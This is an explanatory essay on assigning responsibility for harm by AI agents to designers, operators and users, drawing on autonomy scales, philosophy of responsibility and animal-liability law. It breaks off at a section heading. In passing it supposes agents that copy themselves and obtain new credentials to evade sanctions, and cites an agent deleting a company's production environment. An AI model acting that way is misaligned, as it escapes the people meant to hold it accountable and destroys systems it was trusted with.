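# Who Is Responsible for What an AI System Does on Its Own: Designers, Operators or Users

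## What are limited autonomy and responsibility, and who are the parties?

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems now carry out tasks with many steps and choose those steps themselves. A person asks for a result, and the system searches, writes, buys or sends messages until it produces that result. People may check only the outcome. If one of the steps causes harm, it can be hard to tell who should be held responsible, because no person chose that step.

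Suppose a furniture shop has a customer-service agent on its website. An agent is software built around an AI model that takes actions as well as producing text. The shop pays another company for access to the model, and adds its own instructions and a connection to its order records. A customer writes that a new bunk bed wobbles and that one bolt seems to be missing. The agent looks up the order, concludes that the bolt was a spare, and replies that the bed is safe. That night the bed collapses and a child breaks an arm.

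The company that made the model is the *designer*, which builds or trains the system and sets its general goals and constraints. The shop is the *operator*, which puts the system into service and configures or supervises it. The customer is the *user*, who gives it a particular task or relies on its output. Laws often call the designer a "developer" or "provider" and the operator a "deployer".

The shop's agent has *limited autonomy*, meaning it can choose its own steps within goals and constraints that people have set. An opinion piece in Undark (2026) calls these limits an "authority envelope", which defines what an agent may do, to whom and where. The piece argues that people can grant an agent this bounded authority without treating it as a person.

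### Working alone and choosing one's own ends

Totschnig points out in *Fully autonomous AI* that engineers and philosophers use the word "autonomy" for different things. In robotics it means the capacity to operate without human guidance. Robots on an assembly line can do this because people have carefully prepared their surroundings, while self-driving cars can do it on open roads. In both cases the purpose is fixed beforehand, and the open question is whether the machine can carry it out in the situations it meets. Philosophers who follow Kant mean the capacity to give oneself the law, that is, to decide one's own goal or principle of action.

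A system can be highly autonomous in the engineers' sense without being autonomous at all in Kant's. A self-driving car makes many choices about lanes, gaps and speed on a single trip, but it doesn't decide whether the trip is worth making. The shop's agent may find a way of settling complaints that nobody at the shop or the model company had thought of, but settling complaints is still the goal people gave it. More skill or more time without supervision gives a system more ways to pursue its goal, not the ability to choose it. If training goes wrong and leaves a system with a goal nobody wanted, the system is still not autonomous in Kant's sense, because it didn't choose that goal either.

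In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that people deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. If he is right, a system that works out only the means does not differ in that respect from a responsible person. On Aristotle's account, the difference would be that people form their own characters by what they repeatedly do, and so are partly responsible for the kind of people they become, whereas a model's dispositions come largely from training that somebody else chose.

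This distinction may not hold for every future system. Most writers on long-term AI risk assume that a rational agent would never change its final goal, because changing a goal is a poor way of achieving it. Totschnig disagrees, arguing that an AI with a general understanding of the world and of itself might well revise its goal. A published reply, also titled *Fully Autonomous AI*, disputes a different part of the argument, the claim that an agent that keeps its goal must fall short of full autonomy. This debate matters little for a shop's chatbot. But confusing the two meanings already has consequences. An article on AIhub argues that mistaking functional independence for moral agency gives people a way to deflect responsibility from themselves.

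### Degrees of working alone

Autonomy in the engineers' sense comes in degrees, and people have drawn up scales of it for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) reviews a history of these scales that begins with Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operated undersea equipment and includes the levels used for self-driving cars. For AI agents, it adopts the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers meant it to operate without the user's involvement.

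Feng and colleagues compare cases that differ only in the role left to the user. In each case, the user asks the same model, with the same tools and on the same computer, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

| User's role | What happens to the request | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes code | The user keeps full control, and the agent acts only on request or with approval |
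| 2. Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work | The user can take over any part at any time |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user about directions and preferences | The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
| 4. Approver | The agent works alone and stops only for blockers such as a login, or for a sign-off | The user approves or refuses, and can list beforehand which actions need approval |
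| 5. Observer | The agent plans, researches and writes the whole report | The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

The "operator" of level 1 is a person at a keyboard, and so a user, unlike the furniture shop.

Feng and colleagues claim that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the system is, and this claim matters most for responsibility. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every action, while an agent that can only call a calculator is highly autonomous if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. If the claim is right, an inquiry into an accident cannot end with the finding that the system was acting autonomously, because somebody decided how much it would do alone, and that decision needs a justification like any other.

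But the level in practice can differ from the level on paper. Feng and colleagues worry that users at level 4 will lose interest and approve whatever appears on the screen, and they note that an agent cannot always identify which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. A system with an approval button may in effect run at level 5. The level can also change after the designer sets it. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that a new certificate be required whenever its tools or surroundings change. A new tool, such as one that can alter a database, creates new situations in which the agent ought to ask for approval. If the furniture shop connects its agent to the refund system, the shop has changed what the agent does alone, whatever the model company intended.

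Other scales measure different things, so comparing their level numbers can be misleading. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one that reserves its top level for a system that can perform all tasks without oversight or control. On Feng's scale, even a narrow, unintelligent program reaches the top level if nobody can steer it. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) uses "limited autonomy" for one specific level, where an agent is fully autonomous in some conditions and decides when to hand control back to a human. The broader meaning, freedom to choose steps within goals that people set, covers even Feng's level 5, because a person still made the request.

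### Senses of "responsible"

"The shop is responsible for the accident" could mean at least five things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates the meanings of "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", building on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

*Causal responsibility* is the least demanding kind. An actor has it by being a cause of the outcome, even if not the only or main one. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether the actor's contribution was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. In the bunk-bed case, many things pass this test: the missing bolt, the agent's reply, the shop's decision to let it answer safety questions, the way the model company trained it, and the customer's trust in the answer. Causation therefore doesn't single out any one party. People still tend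 to hear blame in the word "cause", and for that reason NHS England has advised investigators of patient-safety incidents not to use it at all.

*Role-responsibility* means the tasks and duties that come with a position, as when someone speaks of "my responsibilities". These duties apply before anything has gone wrong, as with the shop's duty to sell safe furniture. Porter and colleagues say a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If the shop's agent holds ten thousand conversations a day, for example, a duty to check every one is not achievable for a single employee.

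There are two kinds of moral responsibility. Someone is *answerable* for an outcome if it came about through their own voluntary action, so that others may reasonably ask for their reasons. Someone is *blameworthy* if they also fell short of a moral duty, or of the care and respect that people owe one another, and so deserve resentment or a demand for an apology. Porter and colleagues call these "attributability" and "accountability", respectively. Anyone who is blameworthy is also answerable, but people are often answerable without being blameworthy. For example, the shop's manager may have to explain why an agent was answering questions about safety, and may have a good explanation.

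*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty. Statutes and courts determine who is liable, which can include a person or company that did nothing morally wrong.

Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but not that it can bear the other kinds of responsibility on the list. No legal system treats it as a legal person, and in their view it is not a moral agent because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Their point about legal status is a fact, but they adopt the one about moral agency as a premise. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion by arguing that AI systems lack consciousness or understanding. Anyone who accepts that AI systems are not moral agents has to look to the people and institutions around the machine when asking who is to blame.

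### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person who causes an outcome is morally responsible for it only if they had enough control over it (the *control condition*) and knew or should have known what their conduct might lead to (the *knowledge condition*).

The idea that compulsion and ignorance can excuse an act goes back to Aristotle, who thought acts done from either were involuntary. An act is compelled when its source is outside the person and the person contributes nothing, as when the wind carries someone off. Ignorance excuses an act only if it concerns the particular circumstances, rather than what one ought to do in general. One of Aristotle's examples is a man who set off a catapult when he meant only to show how it worked.

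The best-known modern account of control comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's book *Responsibility and Control* (1998), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes at length. They were responding to a thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt, in which Black wants Jones to do something and will interfere with Jones's deliberation if Jones wavers. Jones does it unprompted, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet seems responsible. Fischer and Ravizza concluded that responsibility requires *guidance control*, meaning that the behaviour must come from a decision process that is the person's own and responds to reasons, but does not require alternatives. A person under hypnosis lacks guidance control because they would behave the same way whatever reasons there were. Porter and colleagues keep an older and simpler wording,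 that the actor could practically have chosen not to be a cause. For companies that launch AI products, the two versions will seldom lead to different conclusions, since such companies normally act on their own reasons and could have declined.

The model company guided the model's training and the shop guided its launch, but neither guided the sentence about the bolt. Any control they had over that sentence came through their earlier decisions. Philosophers dispute whether such indirect control is always enough for responsibility, or whether some harms fall into a *responsibility gap*, where someone should be responsible but nobody meets the conditions.

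The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses an example to show how responsibility depends on knowledge. John presses a button on the wall of a gym. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he does not seem to be to blame, unless the mistake was his own fault because he threw away the staff booklet or ignored a warning sign above the button.

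Most philosophers hold John responsible only if he could reasonably have foreseen the harm, but they disagree about how specific that foresight has to be. Some say he must have been able to foresee that Mary might break her arm, while others say it is enough that he could have foreseen that someone might get hurt. A model company could hardly foresee that its model would misjudge a bolt in one particular bedroom, but it could easily foresee that the model would sometimes give confident answers that were false. Designers could therefore be blamed for the accident if general foresight is enough, but mostly not if the foresight must be specific.

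A second dispute is about whether people are to blame for harm they didn't know they might cause. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that ignorance is blameworthy only if it traces back to an earlier act that the person knew to be wrong at the time. If so, an operator who skipped the documentation without thinking may not be blameworthy at all, and neither may most careless people. Their opponents reply that it can be enough that the person could have known better. Aristotle agrees with the opponents, observing that lawgivers punish ignorance that comes from carelessness because people "have the power of taking care".

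Control and knowledge may overlap. Fischer and Ravizza treat them as separate, which is the orthodox view, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* lists philosophers who treat knowledge as part of control. Their view has some appeal when a machine's behavior surprises its makers, since it is hard to control what one cannot predict.

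### Three kinds of liability

The law adopts only part of this. *Negligence* is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. *Strict liability* is liability for harm whether or not the liable party was careless, and liability for defective products is a standard example. *Vicarious liability* is liability for what another agent did, such as an employer's liability for the acts of an employee.

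Negligence is the closest of these to the moral conditions. Porter and colleagues write that in common-law countries the injured person must show that the other side owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty covers that kind of harm. Strict liability requires no breach, and vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong. If a human employee had carelessly told the customer that the bed was safe, the shop could have been liable for that employee's negligence without being negligent itself. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be negligent in law, so the rule about employees covers the shop's agent only if a court or a legislature extends it.

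### What each party can set, see and stop

The division into designer, operator and user matches how AI companies describe their own business. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes between itself, the operators who build on its programming interface, and the end users. In a deployment like the furniture shop's, what a party can set and stop affects how much control it has, and what it can see affects how much it knows.

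The designer makes the most general decisions: how to train the model, which requests the model refuses, and which uses the contract forbids. It sees test results and patterns across many customers, but it knows nothing about this shop's bolts and may never see the conversation. It can withdraw the model or cut off the shop's access, but both are blunt remedies that would not have caught a single wrong answer one evening.

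The shop decides whether to use an agent, what instructions to give it, which records and tools to connect, and when it must pass a conversation to a human. It could have told the agent to send every question about safety to a member of staff. The shop knows its furniture, can read the logs and complaints, and can switch the agent off within minutes. It cannot look inside the model or retrain it, and must rely on what the designer says about much of the model's behavior.

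The customer sets only the request. They see the reply but not the shop's instructions or the model's error rate, and they may not see a clear sign that a machine wrote it. They can end the chat or ignore the advice. But only the customer can see the wobbling bed.

Designer, operator and user are roles, and one party can hold several. Someone who installs an agent on a home computer and decides which files it may open is both operator and user. A software company that trains its own model, runs it on its own servers and has its own engineers give it tasks is designer, operator and user at once. No other company shares the blame in that case, but there is still the question of what each person inside the company knew and could have stopped.

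## Are AI systems like animals, which act but do not answer for it?

The agent that wrote the reply is also a candidate for blame for the bunk bed, along with the model company, the shop and the customer. Porter and colleagues assumed it was not responsible. Other philosophers have argued the point, and many of them discuss animals, because a dog acts of its own accord and yet nobody thinks it owes an apology. Lawmakers have also had rules for thousands of years about who pays when an animal does harm, and some roboticists and lawyers want to borrow those rules for AI systems.

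### Moral agents without minds

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argue that machines can be moral agents. They set aside consciousness and free will and consider only what an observer could record. They define an agent as something interactive (it changes its state in response to its surroundings), autonomous (it can also change its state without an outside stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). A moral agent is an agent that can cause moral good or evil. Whether something qualifies depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features the observer has chosen to record. A system that seems to rewrite its own rules may, when observed in more detail, prove to follow fixed ones, and at that level it is not an agent.

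Floridi's later chapter *Artificial agents and their moral nature* (2014) illustrates this with two hospital carers, one a human being and the other a machine. An observer watches them through a security camera and cannot tell which is which. Both record the patient's condition, adjust the temperature of the room and revise their procedures based on what worked before, but one kills the patient and the other cures her. Floridi concludes that anyone who counts the human as a moral agent on this evidence has to count the machine as one too.

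Floridi accepts the objection that it would be absurd to blame the machine, but thinks that being the source of a good or evil act is separate from deserving praise or blame for it. A search-and-rescue dog saves lives while playing what it takes to be a game. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother despite trying to avoid both. Floridi calls Oedipus "accountable" but not "responsible". The choice of words is unfortunate because Porter and colleagues use "accountability" for blameworthiness, which Floridi wants to exclude. His accountability is much closer to what they call causal responsibility.

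Calling an AI system accountable still helps people decide what to repair. In Floridi's example, people agree on the share of messages that an email filter may misfile. If the filter exceeds that share, it counts as morally bad and they re-engineer it. He compares this to building higher banks along a river to prevent a flood, which people do without blaming the river. In the same way, calling the furniture shop's agent accountable identifies the source of the false answer but doesn't settle who should have prevented it.

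Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, went further and allowed that a robot could have responsibilities of its own. He started from the usual picture of technology, in which a user harms a victim with a tool and people blame only the user. A guide dog doesn't fit that picture. It is a kind of technology, because people have bred dogs for their own purposes for millennia, but when it guides a blind person well, people praise both the dog and its trainer. Sullins thought some robots were already more like a guide dog than a hammer, though none was as clever as the dog.

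He proposes three tests. The robot must not be under anyone else's direct control. Its behavior must be so complex that people can explain it only by ascribing to the robot intentions to do good or harm. And people must be unable to make sense of that behavior without supposing that the robot has a responsibility to somebody, as a nurse has to a patient. The robot need only appear to have the intentions and beliefs.

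The robot nurse that Sullins imagined did not exist when he wrote, but twenty years later his tests look rather easy to pass. The shop's agent works without direct control, people find it hard to describe its replies without words like "thinks" and "wants", and it writes as if it had a duty to the customer. If appearances are enough, it comes close to being a moral agent, which is a reason to doubt that they are enough. Even Sullins, in a later version of the paper, says that police and military robots that are only partly capable of moral decisions are like guard dogs, and he assigns most of the praise or blame to their owners and operators.

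### Johnson's reply

The philosopher Deborah Johnson rejects machine moral agency. In *Computer systems* (2006), she lists five conditions that traditional accounts place on a moral act and grants that computers meet four of them. A computer does something outwardly, its internal states cause what it does, this has effects, and the effects can help or harm someone. It fails the fifth condition because those internal states are not mental and do not include an "intending to act". Johnson imagines John and Jack, who have identical beliefs and desires about Mary. John picks up a gun and shoots her, while Jack does nothing. She attributes the difference to John's freedom, which she thinks computers lack.

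This is the weaker half of her argument. She admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious, and that nobody can know whether the unpredictability of a learning machine resembles it in the way that matters. If so, it is hard to see how she can conclude that computers will never be moral agents. Sullins makes a similar point against Selmer Bringsjord, whose laboratory programmed a robot called PERI either to hold a globe or to drop it. Bringsjord argued that whatever PERI did came from either its programming or a random factor, and so was never its own free choice. Sullins replies that upbringing, culture and brain chemistry program people too, and that nobody may have the freedom Bringsjord demands.

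The other half of Johnson's argument concerns the involvement of designers and users, and does not depend on freedom. She imagines a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why it was in the field and why it explodes under anyone's weight. She also imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in each and learns the most efficient way to get in. After a while neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. Johnson thinks this makes no difference to their involvement, since they have taken a risk by starting something they do not fully understand.

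She therefore calls computers moral *entities*, which are not neutral but never act alone. The article on AIhub applies the same reasoning to an agent that deletes a company's production environment, the live system the business runs on. Somebody gave the agent permission to delete things, somebody designed its training, and somebody authorised its use.

### Why machines end up beside animals

Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, gives a simple version of the common view. People and dogs both act, while a tree growing leaves does not, but only people can deliberate on reasons. If present AI systems are like dogs in this respect, they can act, but it makes no sense to blame them.

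Language models make the comparison with animals harder to defend than it used to be. Unlike a dog, the shop's agent can give a reason for thinking that the bolt was a spare, consider the customer's objection and withdraw the claim. Anyone who still thinks that such a system is beyond blame needs another argument.

Many philosophers think that ground is consciousness. Himma thinks deliberation itself requires consciousness, and that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel something like pride or shame. Véliz (2021) compares algorithms to the zombies in philosophical thought experiments, which behave exactly like people but have no experiences. She argues that algorithms cannot be autonomous or accountable because they are not sentient. In her view, one must know what pain feels like to understand what it means to inflict it.

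Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that even a robot with every capacity moral agency requires would lack autonomy, because engineers had produced it. They rely on Alfred Mele's theory that an agent's responsibility depends partly on how it came to be the way it is. This argument avoids the dispute about machine consciousness, but it needs an explanation of why engineering a character is so different from bringing up a child.

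On these views, dogs and AI systems are excused from blame for nearly opposite reasons. Dogs are excused because they cannot consider whether they ought to bite, even though they can suffer. A language model can discuss at length whether it ought to do something, but there is no good evidence that it can suffer. If AI systems turned out to be sentient, Véliz's main reason for excusing them would no longer apply, whereas new evidence about dogs' feelings would not make dogs blameworthy.

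### Personhood as a practical tool

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, think societies can give AI systems obligations without settling any of this. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* defines personhood as an addressable bundle of obligations that a community confers because doing so is useful. "Addressable" means that others can identify the entity, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. A community can confer parts of the bundle separately, as with property, where someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it. It could, for example, let people sue an AI agent without giving the agent a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

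Leibo and colleagues worry most about agents with no owner. An agent might earn enough money to pay for its own servers, keep running for years after its owner dies, and then do some harm. They find a precedent in maritime law, where a claimant can sue the ship itself because its owner may be far away or hidden behind shell companies. If nobody comes forward to defend the ship, the court can sell it, and nobody needs to believe that the ship is conscious. A court could likewise seize an agent's funds or cancel a registration that it needs in order to trade.

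A personified AI could differ from a ship. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, largely to recognize the local Māori people's relationship with it as an ancestor. The river's status mostly concerns what people owe to it, whereas a ship is treated as a person so that others can recover what it owes them. Leibo and colleagues think different AI systems may need different bundles of rights and responsibilities.

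A software agent can easily evade sanctions because it might copy itself and obtain new credentials, whereas a person cannot readily change their body or their relationships. Leibo and colleagues describe two remedies. Authorities could give each agent a permanent identity and require a deposit that it forfeits if it misbehaves. Or they could let an agent operate only under supervisors and organisations that vouch for it, and penalise them as well as the agent when it does harm.

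All this concerns whom a claimant can sue, not who is to blame. When a court sells a ship, the owner loses money. Where an owner is easy to find, personhood could leave victims worse off. If the furniture shop's agent were a legal person with a small deposit, and the child's family could sue only the agent, they would lose the chance to recover damages from a solvent defendant.

Leibo and colleagues consider the simpler idea of requiring a responsible human or company for every AI system. They reject it partly because the responsible party may die or hide, and partly because an owner may escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the system did. The second reason is less persuasive, because owners of animals have made the same argument since antiquity, and legislators and judges have often rejected it.

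### How the law treats harm by animals

The Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest written laws (about 450 BC), let a victim sue over damage by a four-footed animal. Later jurists called such damage *pauperies* and defined it as loss that the doer causes without committing a legal wrong. Ulpian explained that an animal cannot commit a wrong because it lacks reason. However careful the owner had been, he still had to pay for the damage or hand the animal over to the victim. Because he could choose, he never had to lose more than the animal was worth. If he sold the animal, liability for damage it had already done passed to the buyer.

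This action applied when a tame animal behaved in a way unusual for its kind and no human was at fault. If someone had goaded a horse into kicking, the victim had to sue that person. If mules ran someone down because the driver was too inexperienced or too weak to hold them, the jurist Gaius considered the driver at fault, since nobody should take on a task when he knows, or ought to know, that his weakness will endanger others. A separate edict covered people who kept bears, lions and other dangerous animals near a public road.

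English and later American judges classified animals by kind. The keeper of a wild animal was strictly liable for the harm it did, even if that particular animal was tame. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which knocked over a booth and injured a woman inside. The judge thought this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but the circus still had to pay because elephants count as wild.

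The keeper of a domestic animal was strictly liable only if they knew that it had a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind. Lawyers call this the *scienter* rule, from the Latin for "knowingly". The common summary, "every dog gets one free bite", is misleading, because a keeper can learn of the danger before any bite, for instance when the dog lunges at the postman, and a careless keeper may be liable in negligence even for the first bite. In England the Animals Act 1971 replaced these rules but kept the distinction between dangerous species and others, and made the keeper's knowledge matter for the others.

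European courts also put animals on trial, mostly between the thirteenth and eighteenth centuries. At Savigny in Burgundy in 1457, a court sentenced a sow to hang for killing a five-year-old boy. Her six piglets had blood on them, but the court did not convict them because nobody could prove they had taken part. Church courts heard cases against rats and locusts that had destroyed crops, and lawyers defended the animals. Historians still disagree about what the participants believed they were doing. Courts no longer try animals, but they still hold owners liable for harm their animals cause.

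### A runaway horse and a runaway robot

The legal philosopher John Danaher gives a test case in *Are robots like animals?* (2019), a post on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions. A man leading his horse through a village loses his grip, and the horse runs wild through the farmers' market.

A Roman judge would have asked why the horse got away. If the man was too weak to hold it, he was at fault in the ordinary sense. If a stallholder had struck the horse, the stallholder was liable. If nobody was at fault, the owner had to pay or give up the horse. An English judge before 1971 would have treated the horse as a domestic animal, so the stallholders would have had to prove either that the man was careless or that he knew this horse was prone to bolt.

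The owner could be worse off under the present English rules. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened several horses, which broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car. The House of Lords, then England's highest court, held the keepers liable by three votes to two even though they had not been careless, because horses in general behave like this when they panic and the keepers knew it.

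The horse could instead be a robot that a delivery company has bought from a manufacturer and sent to a customer with groceries. Its usual route is blocked, so it cuts between two stalls, catches a rope and pulls a canopy down on a shopper, who breaks a wrist. The delivery company is the keeper because it owns the robot and sends it out. The customer is only waiting for the groceries, and nothing in animal law would make them pay.

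The Roman rule would let the company hand over the used robot instead of paying, though the robot may be worth less than the compensation for a broken wrist. Under the old common-law rules, liability would depend on whether judges treated delivery robots as wild or domestic. If they chose domestic, the company would be strictly liable only if it knew of the dangerous tendency. But robots with the same software, unlike horses, are likely to share the same bad habits. If the company heard that another of its robots pulled down a canopy in a different town last month, it knows about this robot's tendency too. It would therefore escape strict liability only for the fleet's first such accident, not for each robot's first. On the reasoning in *Mirvahedy*, the company might have to pay even for the first accident if it knew that these robots leave their route when something blocks it.

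### Proposals to treat robots as animals

Enrique Schaerer, Richard Kelley and Monica Nicolescu proposed a "Robots as Animals" framework in 2009. Its central rule, which Danaher quotes, is that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for supervising it negligently, as the owner of a domesticated animal is. This is milder than the Roman rule or the rule for tigers, because an owner who takes reasonable care is not liable.

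What counts as reasonable supervision would have to depend on how much the machine does alone. A rider holds the reins, but a farmer with sheep on a hillside relies on fences and an occasional visit. At the top of Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent works through a whole task while the user only observes. Supervising it would have to mean choosing suitable tasks, restricting its tools, reading its logs and being able to stop it quickly, since the user can hardly approve each step. The delivery company could satisfy this rule without anyone watching the robot when it reached the market.

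In 2010 the same researchers, with Micaela Gomez, added a distinction between dangerous and safe robots, with dangerous dogs in mind, and suggested that bans or restrictions might suit the dangerous ones. Asaro (2016), in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, asks how anyone would establish that an AI system is properly domesticated and stays so. Unlike a cow, which does not turn into a tiger, a system that keeps learning may change after its release, and the person liable for it may not know how much it can change. Even a system that does not learn may behave differently after an update from its maker.

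It may be a mistake to classify models at all, because the same model is harmless when it drafts birthday messages and dangerous when it controls a pump in a chemical plant. Classifying uses would track the danger better. Feng and colleagues similarly want a new certificate whenever an agent's tools or surroundings change.

Asaro also worries that if owners or makers were strictly liable, as a tiger's keeper is, they would face large and uncertain risks, and might hold back useful systems or go out of business. He thinks it is unjust to make people liable unless they can understand the risk and have some means of controlling it. This is a reason not to hold a small shop strictly liable for a model it cannot inspect, but it applies much less to the company that trained the model.

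Kate Darling, a robotics researcher at MIT, makes the widest use of animal history. In *The New Breed*, Darling (2022) treats people's long experience with working animals and pets as a better guide to robots than stories about artificial humans. The website Robotics Through Science Fiction (2022) points out that the comparison avoids disputes about how autonomous a robot is. People can decide whether a horse's owner should pay for damage without first measuring the horse's autonomy. Darling has also compared, half in jest, the old animal trials with proposals that assign too much agency to robots when they cause harm. People no longer expect a pig or a small child to answer for breaking moral rules, and she sees no better reason to expect it of a robot.

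### Made by people, not tamed by them

Johnson returned to the subject in 2018 with Mario Verdicchio in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*. They agree that makers and owners should be liable for what robots do, but they think animals are the wrong model. An owner can only train an animal that nature has supplied, whereas people create every part of a robot. They understand its circuits completely, write its software, and set up any learning it does. Johnson and Verdicchio would base liability on robots being manufactured products that are somewhat unpredictable.

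Danaher disputes each step. He doubts that the contrast between natural and artificial matters, since nobody who builds a robot today invented all its materials and methods, and people have shaped domestic animals by selective breeding for many generations. He also denies that robot makers have complete knowledge of their robots, because they work in teams, rely on existing components, and use some software that people cannot readily interpret. He adds that knowing how something works does not make a person responsible for it. For example, biologists have mapped the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but they are not held responsible for what the worms do.

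Danaher points out that people could control animals far more tightly than they do. The neuroscientist José Delgado once stopped a charging bull with a radio signal to electrodes in its brain, but no law requires farmers to implant electrodes in their cattle. Danaher suspects this is mainly because it would be cruel. If so, how much control society demands of a keeper depends partly on the moral status of what is kept. People who think robots have no moral status can't object on those grounds to requiring an off-switch, a speed limit or constant recording, so the keeper of a robot could face a stricter standard than the keeper of a horse.

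Danaher has the stronger argument about knowledge, even more so now than in 2019. Nobody wrote an instruction that made the shop's agent take a missing bolt for a spare. Training produced that tendency, and the company that did the training might not be able to find it. But Johnson and Verdicchio are right that the comparison with animals leaves out the designer. The law on harm by animals mainly concerns keepers, with only a small part about breeders. Unlike a breeder, a model company can test its model in a million situations before selling access to it and alter every copy afterwards. Animal law is therefore much more useful for understanding the operator's responsibility than the designer's.

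Danaher defends the comparison most convincingly as an answer to people who say that a robot's makers or owners should not be liable because it acts autonomously. Horses act autonomously too, and their owners are often liable.

### Slaves, children and employees

Unlike a horse, an AI agent can order furniture or agree to a price, so some lawyers look to Roman slavery for a model. Slaves were human beings whom the law treated as property, yet they ran shops, managed estates and made contracts that bound their masters. A master could grant a slave a fund called a *peculium* to trade with, and was usually liable on the slave's contracts only up to the fund's value. Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium", meaning capital or insurance that must back an agent before it can do business.

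This could work well for contracts, because a trading partner can check the size of the fund before agreeing. It is less suitable for accidents, because the injured shopper in the market never agreed to deal with the robot, and a fund that easily covers a mistaken order for napkins may not cover a broken wrist. Slaves are also a bad model for blame. Roman law denied them standing even though they could understand what they were doing and answer for it, and Roman courts punished them for crimes. A proposal to make AI systems legal persons might give standing to something that is not capable of responsibility.

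Asaro notes that parents may be liable for what their small children do but usually not for what their adult children do, because adult children have learned enough about the world to be legal agents themselves. A parent's liability ends when another responsible person takes over. An AI system does not become a responsible person by learning from its users, so a model company's responsibility does not fade in the same way. The company's share could pass to the operator or the users who taught the system, but not to the system.

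Comparing AI agents to employees raises the same difficulty. An employer is liable if a driver hits a parked car while making deliveries, but if the driver hits it while using the truck to visit a friend, only the driver is liable. Excusing the employer is fair only because the car's owner can still sue the driver. If the furniture shop argues that its agent went beyond its instructions, like the driver on a private trip, the family cannot sue the agent instead, because the agent has no money and is not a legal person.

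### Who keeps a model that runs as thousands of copies?

Animal law presupposes one animal, in one place, with someone close enough to restrain it. The shop's agent is one of perhaps thousands running at the same time on the same model, on servers owned by the model company or a third firm. The shop has never physically possessed it.

English law allows an animal to have more than one keeper, because the 1971 Act defines a keeper as anyone who owns the animal or has it in their possession. By analogy, the model company would be a keeper because it owns the model. The shop is like someone who hires a horse for the day. It decides where the agent goes and what the agent can reach, but it did not train the agent and cannot keep it. The stable answers for hiring out a horse it knows tends to bolt, and the rider answers for taking an ordinary horse through a crowded market. In the same way, the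 model company would answer for tendencies that all the copies share, and the shop for its own instructions and connections. Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer is closer to a traditional keeper, because the maker can no longer watch the model or call it back.

Asaro points out that it is unclear whether one running instance of a program or all its copies together should count as a single legal subject. Animal law rarely raises that question, but for AI the answer affects how, for example, the rule about a keeper's knowledge applies. A complaint about one shop's agent is evidence about every agent that runs on the same model. The shop sees only its own complaints, while the model company can collect everyone's, so the company is likely to learn of a dangerous tendency first.

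What counts as a surprise also depends on the number of conversations. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer about product safety once in a million conversations. A shop with ten thousand conversations a day would expect one about every hundred days. If all the copies together hold fifty million conversations a day, the model company should expect about fifty dangerous answers a day. The shop might reasonably call the answer about the bunk bed a freak event, but the model company could not, even though it did not know where or when it would happen.

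Remedies are also harder to target with AI systems than with animals. A court that orders the destruction of a dangerous dog removes the danger. Deleting the shop's agent would leave the same model running for thousands of other businesses, and withdrawing the model would disrupt all of them, including those with no complaints. A Roman owner could surrender the animal to the victim, but surrendering an agent would be no sacrifice, since its owner could start an identical copy within seconds.

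The old rules on strays are more helpful. Leibo and colleagues looked to ships and slaves for ways of dealing with an agent that has no owner, but the 1971 Act has a simpler provision. If an animal no longer has an owner or anyone in possession of it, its last keeper remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one. If legislators adopted that rule for AI agents, nobody could escape liability by abandoning a running agent. The rule would do little for a victim if the last keeper had died without money or had always been anonymous, so a power to seize the agent's own funds would still be useful in those cases.

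## Does a machine that learns leave nobody responsible?

The law often makes owners pay for harm their animals do, even if the owners were careful, but someone can owe money for harm without being to blame for it. When a system has learned its behavior instead of following a programmer's instructions, perhaps nobody is to blame for what it does. The best-known argument for this is in Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which named the problem.

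### Matthias's argument

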